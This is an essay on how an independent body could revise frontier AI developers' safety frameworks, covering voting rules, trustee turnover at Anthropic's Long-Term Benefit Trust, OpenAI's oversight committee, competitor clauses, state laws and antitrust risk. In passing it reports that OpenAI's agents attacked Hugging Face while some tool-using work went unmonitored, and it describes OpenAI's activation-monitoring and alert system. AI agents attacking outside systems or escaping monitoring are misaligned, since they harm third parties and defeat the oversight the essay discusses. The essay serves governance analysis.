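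In most known cases, the objection is to putting every rule at the same level. Anthropic's quarterly tests and its unmeasurable safety buffer were both methods, so four members could have replaced either at one meeting. Changing its early threshold for self-replication would have needed five votes, which shouldn't have been hard to get given how good the reasons were.

The body could also have a duty to act. The Charities Act obliges trustees to seek a new use for a charity's money when the case calls for one. Similarly, when staff reported that they couldn't meet a rule, the body might have 30 days either to replace it with the nearest rule they could meet or to confirm that the company must stop the activity. Sometimes staff can't meet a rule because nobody can measure what it requires. The second option is essential because at other times the model is too dangerous for the protections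 they have, and the rule is working as intended.

The undertaking to pause is a harder case because it was a commitment. Under the charity standard, Anthropic would have had to persuade an outsider that the promise had failed. The outsider might have allowed only a narrow exemption, or might have wrongly refused altogether, and a careful developer would have lost ground to careless ones. No voting rule removes that risk. Doing without such rules also has a drawback, because then "the central principle is trust", as thezvi puts it. Outside consent is worth the delays mainly to people who won't rely on that trust, or who think the next managers may deserve less of it.

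A text that is hard to amend can last if people have another way to adapt. Scher and colleagues point out that states have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but have adapted it through conferences every five years. States have never amended the Outer Space Treaty either, but they have negotiated new agreements alongside it. An AI developer can't wait five years between changes, but it too can add a stricter rule alongside an old one instead of amending it.

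The amendment rules need as much protection as anything they guard. If four members could change the number of votes required, they could get around the five-vote rule. The Trust's right to approve certain Risk Reports already has this weakness. Changing the voting rules, abolishing the body or withdrawing the framework should need at least the outside consent required to change a commitment. Otherwise a company that couldn't get a change through the body could get rid of the body, much as Pennsylvania's legislature did with its censors.

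## Who should sit on the body, and who can remove them?

A rule that takes five votes out of seven to loosen a threshold offers little protection if the chief executive can choose the members or remove those who object. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, lists options for such a board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision-making and resources, and discusses how each would affect the board's ability to reduce risk. It is a useful checklist, but it rests mostly on reasoning and a few examples, because too few companies had set up such boards for anyone to compare results.

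Studies of ordinary company boards provide some quantitative evidence. David Yermack found in 1996 that large American companies with smaller boards tended to have higher market values. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black found in 2002 that companies with more independent directors did no better in the long run. But a revision body may have to defend safeguards that make the company less valuable, and neither finding is much help in judging who would do that well. Most advice on the subject, including what follows, is judgement informed by a handful of cases.

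### Nine trustees in three years

Anthropic's board chose the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, after a year-long search. Anthropic said then that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When it announced a new trustee in January 2026, it added that the trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with" the company (Anthropic, 2026).

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
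|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving | |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy | 2023 | December 2023 | Possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, which he runs |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 | Government post in AI safety |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
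| Zach Robinson | Charity management | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and government | January 2026 | August 2026 | Job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | Still serving | |

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one of the Trust's five seats was still empty when Stubbs joined. Going by these dates, the Trust has not had all five members since December 2023.

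The turnover came at a bad time for the safety policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its undertaking to pause, a change on which its board had to consult the Trust first. The Trust had three members when the new text took effect. Cuéllar had served for about five weeks and Fontaine for about eight months, so only Shah had been a trustee when Anthropic published the original policy. Bahl and Robinson may have joined earlier discussions, since a rewrite of that size probably took months. Still, a permanent body is useful partly because its members can remember why the company made a promise, and most of the trustees who might have remembered had left.

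The trustees' expertise has also shifted. Christiano was the only founding trustee known mainly for technical research on AI safety, and the Trust has not replaced him with anyone similar, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields. Shah explained Cuéllar's appointment by citing AI's growing part in competition between nations. That is a fair reason for a company often in conflict with its own government to want lawyers and security experts, but they will be less help in detecting whether a new definition of "doubling" loosens a threshold. Stubbs may be more help with that, because he has run large scientific projects and has written about how to reproduce research done with AI when a model can answer the same question differently each time, a problem that also affects safety tests.

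### Size and expertise

At least two members of a revision body should be able to read a test report without help. If only one can, the others can't easily tell whether that member's technical objections are serious or eccentric. The body also needs someone who can spot loopholes in a draft, and members who know about the dangers the framework covers, such as biological weapons. Seven seats are enough for this, while a body of twenty would struggle to meet at short notice.

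The body needs a rule for empty seats. If the Trust decides by a simple majority of the trustees in office, two people could have chosen a new trustee in the spring of 2026. A revision body could avoid this by setting its voting threshold as a share of all seats, filled or not, as Pennsylvania's Council of Censors did. A decision that needs five votes would then still need five when two seats are empty. But a company with a say in appointments could stop the body from acting by leaving seats unfilled, so an outsider should be able to fill any seat that has been empty for, say, 60 days.

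### The same people on both boards

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee still has a technical expert as its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. OpenAI named three other members in 2024: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. All three may still serve, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a full list of members since Christiano's appointment.

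The committee's independence depends on the nonprofit board to which it belongs. Until September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined OpenAI's boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers, and argues that most directors have business ties that could affect their judgement when the mission and profit conflict. Sam Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so on a narrow definition nearly all the others are independent. The company's board decides for itself whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

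By appointing Christiano, OpenAI appears to have met the attorneys general's late-October deadline for a second nonprofit-only director about seven weeks early. He is only an observer on the company's board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). Two people now owe their duties to the nonprofit alone, which helps in a committee of about five, but they are heavily outnumbered on the full board.

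Christiano's appointment is hard to dismiss as symbolic, because a company looking for an agreeable committee member would probably have chosen someone else. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

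Christiano's career also shows how few people are available. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped oversee Anthropic, worked for the government, and now helps oversee OpenAI. A ban on anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude many of the people best able to understand its models. It seems better to require members to disclose old ties and sell any shares they hold in AI companies, and to bar only those with current business interests. Someone other than the company's directors should decide which interests count.

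### Terms, pay and the next job

A one-year renewable term makes it easy to drop a member who turns out badly, but also one who disagrees too often. Whoever decides on renewal therefore has some influence over every vote. At the Trust, the other trustees decide. This is much better than leaving the decision to managers, as OpenAI does with its Safety Advisory Group, but the trustees could still drop a lone dissenter within a year.

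Institutions that want independent judgement often give their members long terms. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single term of up to twelve years. Full terms on the US Federal Reserve's board last fourteen years and are staggered. A revision body of seven could have single seven-year terms, with one ending each year. A company that controlled every new appointment would need four years to gain a majority, and five to gain enough votes to loosen a threshold.

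This calculation assumes that members stay. Four of the five founding trustees left within 28 months, mostly for ordinary reasons, and no rule can stop people from changing jobs. Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so an expert appointed in 2026 for a seven-year term could still be serving in 2033 with knowledge only of 2026's models. Five years might be a reasonable compromise, though that number is a guess.

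Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic says it pays them only for their time and service. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but trustees may still hope for a job at the company. Cuéllar went straight from the Trust to a senior position at Anthropic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, he reports to Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board that the trustees help choose. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company during his six months as a trustee. But future trustees now know that the role can lead to a much better-paid job, and outsiders cannot tell whether that affects their advice.

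A revision body could forbid members to work for the developer for two years after they leave the body. Some good candidates would refuse to join on those terms, but the rule is probably still worth having because it would also put off people who saw membership as a way to get a job with the developer.

When revisions come only weeks apart, as Anthropic's have, nobody can study each one properly in a few evenings. Members might need to work two days a week, for a fee set before they join and paid from a fund that managers can't cut. They should also avoid other work for the company. Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research as well as serve as a trustee. The research role is harmless in itself but could make it awkward for him to criticise colleagues later.

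### Founders, outsiders and chosen successors

The founders know better than anyone what they meant by the framework's purpose, but they usually also own a large part of the company and have spent years arguing for its strategy. A founder could attend the body's meetings as an observer, which would make use of their knowledge without giving them control. OpenAI uses observers in the other direction, with Kolter and Christiano. Founders could also write down, at the start, what each commitment is for and what would count as a good reason to drop it. This record wouldn't account for new facts, but it would stay the same even if the founders later had reasons to prefer a looser rule.

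Outsiders have less to gain from a launch, but they know mostly what the company tells them. They need their own staff, perhaps three or four people who can repeat a test or read internal messages. Employees on loan from the company would be cheaper and better informed, but they would later return to work for the managers they had been questioning. The Delaware Department of Justice partly addressed this problem at OpenAI by obtaining a promise that the nonprofit would have access to the company's models, advanced research and employees. If the committee can use that access, its members could question an engineer directly instead of waiting for a report from the engineer's manager.

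In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett also argued for an audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. Such a team might have told OpenAI's directors about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if its auditors had understood the message board better than the engineers who saw it.

When members choose their own successors, the developer doesn't control appointments, and members tend to choose people who share their view of the job. This can preserve the body's purpose for a long time. JASON, a group of scientists that has advised the American government since 1960, selects its own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its contract with JASON after the group refused to admit people the agency had proposed. JASON soon found another sponsor in the Pentagon and kept control of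 its membership.

However, a self-selecting group can drift from its purpose as easily as a company can. Each of the Trust's recent appointments is easy to defend, but the resulting body has no specialist in AI safety research, and nobody outside it had the power to object. A mixed method would reduce this danger. The members might choose four of the seven, a university or scientific academy two, and the company one. The company would then have an ally on the body but no control over the vote. An academy might choose on reputation rather than relevant knowledge, so the members should be able to reject a candidate once, with published reasons.

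### Removing a member

A chief executive who can't persuade a member may try to remove them. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, said in a podcast interview the next year that before the vote he had misled other directors to try to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper he disliked. This is her side of a bitter dispute, but the incentive exists either way, and designers of a revision body should assume that someone will eventually act on it.

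Members of OpenAI's committee have little visible protection against removal. The nonprofit's directors choose the board's members, and most of them also sit on the company's board, so they could presumably vote to replace Kolter or Christiano. The Delaware announcement says only that Kolter will "initially" be the chair. California's right to notice of changes to the committee's authority probably wouldn't cover a change of members. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might or might not include dismissing a chair.

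At the Trust, a majority can presumably decline to re-elect a trustee when their one-year term ends. Anthropic hasn't explained in its announcements whether anyone can remove a trustee sooner.

A revision body could allow removal only for listed causes, such as an undisclosed financial interest, a serious leak or a long failure to attend. Five of the other six members would have to agree, and an outside arbitrator would have to confirm that the cause was real. How a member voted should never be a cause. These rules would sometimes protect a useless member, but a body of seven can survive that more easily than the removal of its critics.

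### Who checks the body?

This independence could leave seven people with considerable power and nobody to answer to. They might become lazy, or grow so attached to an old rule that they refuse every change. Courts can correct some failures, especially breaches of procedure, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Morley and colleagues mention only the company and long-standing stockholders as having that right at Anthropic. A developer could also give it to an outside charity by contract. Even then, judges would be reluctant to decide whether a biology test had the right pass mark.

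Attorneys general can act for the public, but they lack technical knowledge. OpenAI's agreement with California addresses this by letting the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Leaders of the nonprofit and the company must also meet regularly with the attorney general's office, although nothing about those meetings is public. But attorneys general have many other cases and have interests other than safety. The agreement also requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, so the state has an economic stake in the company it is watching. No comparable agreement covers Anthropic.

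Outside auditors are better suited to routine checks than to deciding whether the body's members judged well. Once a year, they could verify that members received the evidence they asked for, declared their interests and followed their own voting rules. Neither the company nor the body should choose the auditors, since both would want a favorable report.

Employees may notice problems sooner than any auditor. California's AI safety law protects certain staff who report serious dangers. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly. A revision body outside the company's board would not receive those reports automatically, so its founding rules should entitle it to them. Staff also need somewhere to report problems with the body itself, such as members approving a change without reading the evidence.

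Publishing the body's work lets outsiders judge it. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the same standard could apply to a committee like his. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee offers a workable model for publishing while protecting frank discussion. It releases each member's vote immediately, detailed minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. A revision body could publish votes and dissents with each new version of the framework, and release the underlying papers once they would no longer help an attacker or a competitor. Anthropic does not appear to have published its trustees' advice on any revision of its policy, including the one that ended the commitment to pause.

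## How should the body respond to what other developers and lawmakers do?

Managers who want to loosen a safety rule can often point to a competitor that does without it, and staff who want a better safeguard can point to a competitor that has one. A revision body should listen to both, because the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. But copying an unnecessary safeguard mostly wastes money, while copying a weak one can put people in danger. The body should therefore demand much better evidence before it weakens a safeguard to match a competitor than before it strengthens one.

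Developers have raised their standards by borrowing from each other. METR reports that sixteen companies agreed to write their own frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published the first one, and that four more joined later. OpenAI acknowledges in the footnotes of its Preparedness Framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

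Weaker practice can spread in the same way. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. When Anthropic dropped some in 2026, GovAI worried that other developers would use this as an excuse to weaken their own.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about competitors

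Both companies' frameworks have rules for responding to competitors. Anthropic's are in an appendix that describes three scenarios. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Developer | What competitors have done | Evidence required | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | May lower the safeguards it requires in that area |
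| Anthropic | None will soon have a highly capable model, but Anthropic has one or is about to | Clear evidence | Delays its work as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | All that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence | Matches or exceeds their overall protection, delaying its work if necessary |
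| Anthropic | One has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Makes a "significant effort" to match it, but does not necessarily delay its work |

OpenAI's clause allows it to reduce its safeguards in response to a competitor, while Anthropic's scenarios require it to take on extra duties. Because both companies ask for good evidence first, uncertainty about what a competitor is doing keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but may mean that Anthropic's extra duties never apply. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

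Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it first appeared, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The clause is narrower than the announcement's phrase "we may adjust our requirements" suggests. OpenAI must meet the conditions described earlier and also share information to support its claim that it is still more protective than the competitor.

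Such a clause sometimes makes sense. Suppose a competitor publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a weapon. Nobody can recall the model, so OpenAI's filter against the same help might prevent little harm while still inconveniencing biologists. The argument for the clause is much weaker if the competitor runs the model on its own servers and could fix the fault within a week. OpenAI's clause treats both cases alike, although OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than the competitor should force it to tighten its safeguards again once the competitor does.

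OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient. This is a routine part of its decisions, and none of the clause's conditions apply to it. A competitor's carelessness could therefore lower what counts as "sufficient" without OpenAI adjusting or announcing anything. A revision body that voted only on amendments would see neither these safeguards decisions nor uses of the clause. It should have to approve any use of the clause and should receive every safeguards decision that relied on competitors' risks.

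Anthropic is more open about similar reasoning. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must explain in its Risk Report how competitors compare and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers can then at least see the argument and dispute it.

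Anthropic's scenarios leave large gaps, though. A model that is dangerous only because it helps with biological weapons isn't "highly capable", so the first two scenarios don't cover it. The second scenario also requires every relevant competitor to be careful. If four competitors had highly capable models and three could show that catastrophic risk was contained, Anthropic would have no duty to match those three because the fourth was careless.

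The third scenario is probably the most useful to a revision body, because it requires only one competitor to do something well. A possible test is the monitoring system OpenAI described in August 2026, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

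If a competitor described a new monitoring system in a blog post, Anthropic would have to decide whether the system was significantly better than its own, whether the post was strong evidence that it worked as described, and whether Anthropic could build one at a similar cost. It could answer no to any of these questions in private. A revision body could require managers to answer them in writing within, say, 60 days of a competitor announcing a major safeguard.

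### How two developers can lower each other's standards

In this invented example, developers A and B each have safeguards that let through 10 of every 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. Weaker safeguards would cost less and annoy fewer customers. Each company allows itself to weaken its safeguards if the other is less careful but promises, as OpenAI does, to remain the stricter of the two.

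If both companies could measure accurately, the promise would prevent a spiral. The stricter company could relax until it was almost as lax as the other, but the laxer one could not relax at all. But here each company bans suspicious users in ways the other can't observe, so each overestimates the other's failures by 6 per 1,000. Each then relaxes until it lets through 2 fewer per 1,000 than it thinks the other does.

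A first estimates that B lets through 16, and relaxes to 14. B then estimates that A lets through 20, and relaxes to 18. The table shows the later rounds, with and without a fixed minimum standard that forbids a company from letting through more than 20, whatever its competitor does.

| Harmful requests let through per 1,000 | No minimum: A / B | Both have the minimum: A / B | Only A has the minimum: A / B |
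|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| A relaxes | 14 / 10 | 14 / 10 | 14 / 10 |
| B relaxes | 14 / 18 | 14 / 18 | 14 / 18 |
| A's second turn | 22 / 18 | 20 / 18 | 20 / 18 |
| B's second turn | 22 / 26 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 24 |
| A's third turn | 30 / 26 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 24 |
| B's third turn | 30 / 34 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 24 |

Without a minimum, the companies end up letting through 64 of 2,000 requests instead of 20, and their standards are still falling. Each time a company relaxed its standards, it believed it was still the stricter one. It could also argue that it had hardly increased the overall risk, since anyone it refused could supposedly get the same answer from its competitor.

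The minimum stops the decline, but both companies settle at it, which is twice as bad as where they started. The body should therefore set the minimum at a level it would accept permanently, rather than one it expects never to reach. A's minimum also restrains B, even if B has none, because B compares itself with A. That restraint would fail if B could compare itself with a careless third company instead. OpenAI's clause allows this, since any other frontier developer can trigger it.

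Real companies would probably notice an error as large as the one in the example, and OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation in order to catch such errors. But smaller errors would produce the same decline more slowly. Two companies could also avoid the decline by each assuming that the other's safeguards are somewhat better than they look, to correct for what it can't see.

### What the law requires

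California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that make the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The central duty, as quoted by METR, is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and governs itself. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

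California law requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The justification can come after the change and doesn't have to convince anyone. The law also sets no minimum level of protection. If all large developers weakened their safeguards, the industry consensus that the law requires them to consider would weaken too.

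The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Once a model is on the market, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that the framework, or their adherence to it, has become materially inadequate. They must check whether the framework suits the risks, including those they expect over the next year, and whether they have followed it. Each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why, and the EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

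Under the Code, a framework should also be at least "state of the art", which is a higher standard than matching what most companies do. A revision body would benefit from using the same standard. Google DeepMind's rule for updating its framework, as METR quotes it, closely resembles the Code's, with a yearly assessment of whether the framework is adequate and whether the company is adhering to it. This suggests that regulators can improve a company's procedures, though it is weak evidence of whether the company's thresholds are right.

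Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for outside audits from 2028. Auditors could discover that a company had ignored its own rules, which neither a published justification nor a changelog would reveal. Anthropic already promises to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but that review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so a company could pass such a review with a very weak framework. If the Illinois audits work similarly, the revision body will still have to judge whether the rules are good enough.

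These laws make a company's own promises enforceable, which gives companies an incentive to promise less. A company can deal with this by keeping two documents, as OpenAI (2026) does with its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The legal duty to justify a change may therefore not apply to the framework that contains the more ambitious promises. A revision body needs authority over both documents, and a company should need its approval to move a promise from the enforceable one to the voluntary one.

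### Proposals for a federal minimum

A national law could impose the same minimum on every American developer. Sam Altman wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI would welcome "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI also called that month for international standards, with shared definitions of good evidence and "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards".

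Anthropic's safety policy is more specific about who would decide, recommending that third parties determine which developers must submit a risk analysis and whether each analysis is adequate. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Until governments act, independent standards bodies or auditors might do some of this work voluntarily.

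None of this was close to becoming law in September. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration rejected the idea and the president called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a hoax. An American minimum would also not cover Chinese developers, as China's state media pointed out, and "consistent" requirements could mean replacing stricter state laws with a weaker national one. A revision body can't do much about any of this, but it can decide in advance that a new law may raise the company's minimum but never lower it. Otherwise, managers might treat a weak compromise passed by Congress as proof that the company's own rules were excessive.

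### Finding out what competitors do

Competitors publish their frameworks but hide most of their conduct. Until the summer of 2026, an outsider reading OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could not have known that the company did not monitor some of the training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI disclosed the gap only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks is the easiest place to start because it arranges extracts by subject. A body could quickly see how other companies define a biological threshold or decide when to stop development. But the current edition dates from December 2025 and describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced five times. It also compares what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

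The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is closer to actual practice. OpenAI names it among the groups whose feedback it may use in deciding which dangers to track, and Google DeepMind draws on information from industry forums when it assesses its framework. Because the forum's members are the developers themselves, it is better placed to report what they agree on than to tell them they are all doing too little.

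Incident reports are valuable because they show where safeguards failed in practice. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office is due to publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027. A revision body could use these summaries to learn what went wrong, but it might not be able to tell which company's rules had allowed it.

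External reviewers can see the most of what different developers do. METR has examined Anthropic's internal data and also assesses OpenAI's models, so it may know more about the differences between the two companies than either of them does. It can't pass all of this on. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids reviewers to disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Reviewers could still publish combined findings, such as how many of the companies they examined monitor all internal use of their models. Readers might guess which companies the findings describe, because there are so few at the frontier, but even a rough count would be more reliable than each company's estimate of the others.

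How much proof the body needs should depend on what it plans to do with the information. An unverified blog post is enough reason to investigate a stronger safeguard. If managers want to relax a rule because a competitor has no equivalent, the body should insist on evidence from someone who has looked inside that company, or from tests of a model that anyone can access.

### Is common practice good enough?

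If twelve developers' frameworks share a threshold, their agreement is weaker evidence that the threshold is sensible than it would be if the developers had studied the danger separately. They borrow from each other's frameworks, and all of them follow an idea that METR introduced, so twelve similar documents may represent only a few independent judgments. There is also no long record without catastrophes to support the threshold, because models have only recently become capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe.

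All twelve frameworks in METR's count have some provision for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic was one of the eight, and has since made its firmest promises to delay depend on what competitors do. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation among the dangers they cover, so a body that copied the typical framework would leave it out, whether or not the other ten companies had good reasons for omitting it.

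American courts faced a similar question in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that lost a barge in a storm in 1928. The tug had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, and the owner argued that it had followed the custom of the trade. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. His task was easier because radios were cheap and known to work, whereas the best safeguards for an AI model are often expensive and unproven.

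Common practice is still useful for deciding when a company should have to explain itself. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures to protect model weights from theft, so a company without any should have to justify the omission. Having such measures shows only that a company isn't unusually careless, and the body would still need to ask whether the company's measures would stop the thieves it is worried about.

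### Can competitors agree on limits?

Developers could prevent a decline most directly by agreeing on a minimum. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly doing something similar. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies expressed support.

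The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

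These are only allegations, and a court may well find that an essay and some approving replies don't amount to an agreement. But the plaintiffs' legal argument has a serious precedent. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because an exception for dangerous goods and services would in effect repeal the antitrust law. Industries can lawfully write joint technical standards, and courts generally weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. A shared method for testing a filter would therefore be much easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast companies improve their models.

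Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government could issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without taking part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. That is true of work OpenAI does alone, but starting without an exemption or a law is riskier when the work depends on a competitor's promise.

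A revision body can lawfully read a competitor's published framework and decide independently to match it. It should record its own reasons, and keep launch dates, prices and plans for computing power out of any discussion with other developers. If it wants a comparison based on private information, an outside reviewer should collect the data and return only combined results. A plaintiff might quote even a public promise like Anthropic's, to delay its work if all its competitors are careful, though promising to respond to what others do is not the same as making an agreement with them. A fixed minimum that the company adopts alone carries much less legal risk, and in the example with A and B it was enough to stop both companies' decline.
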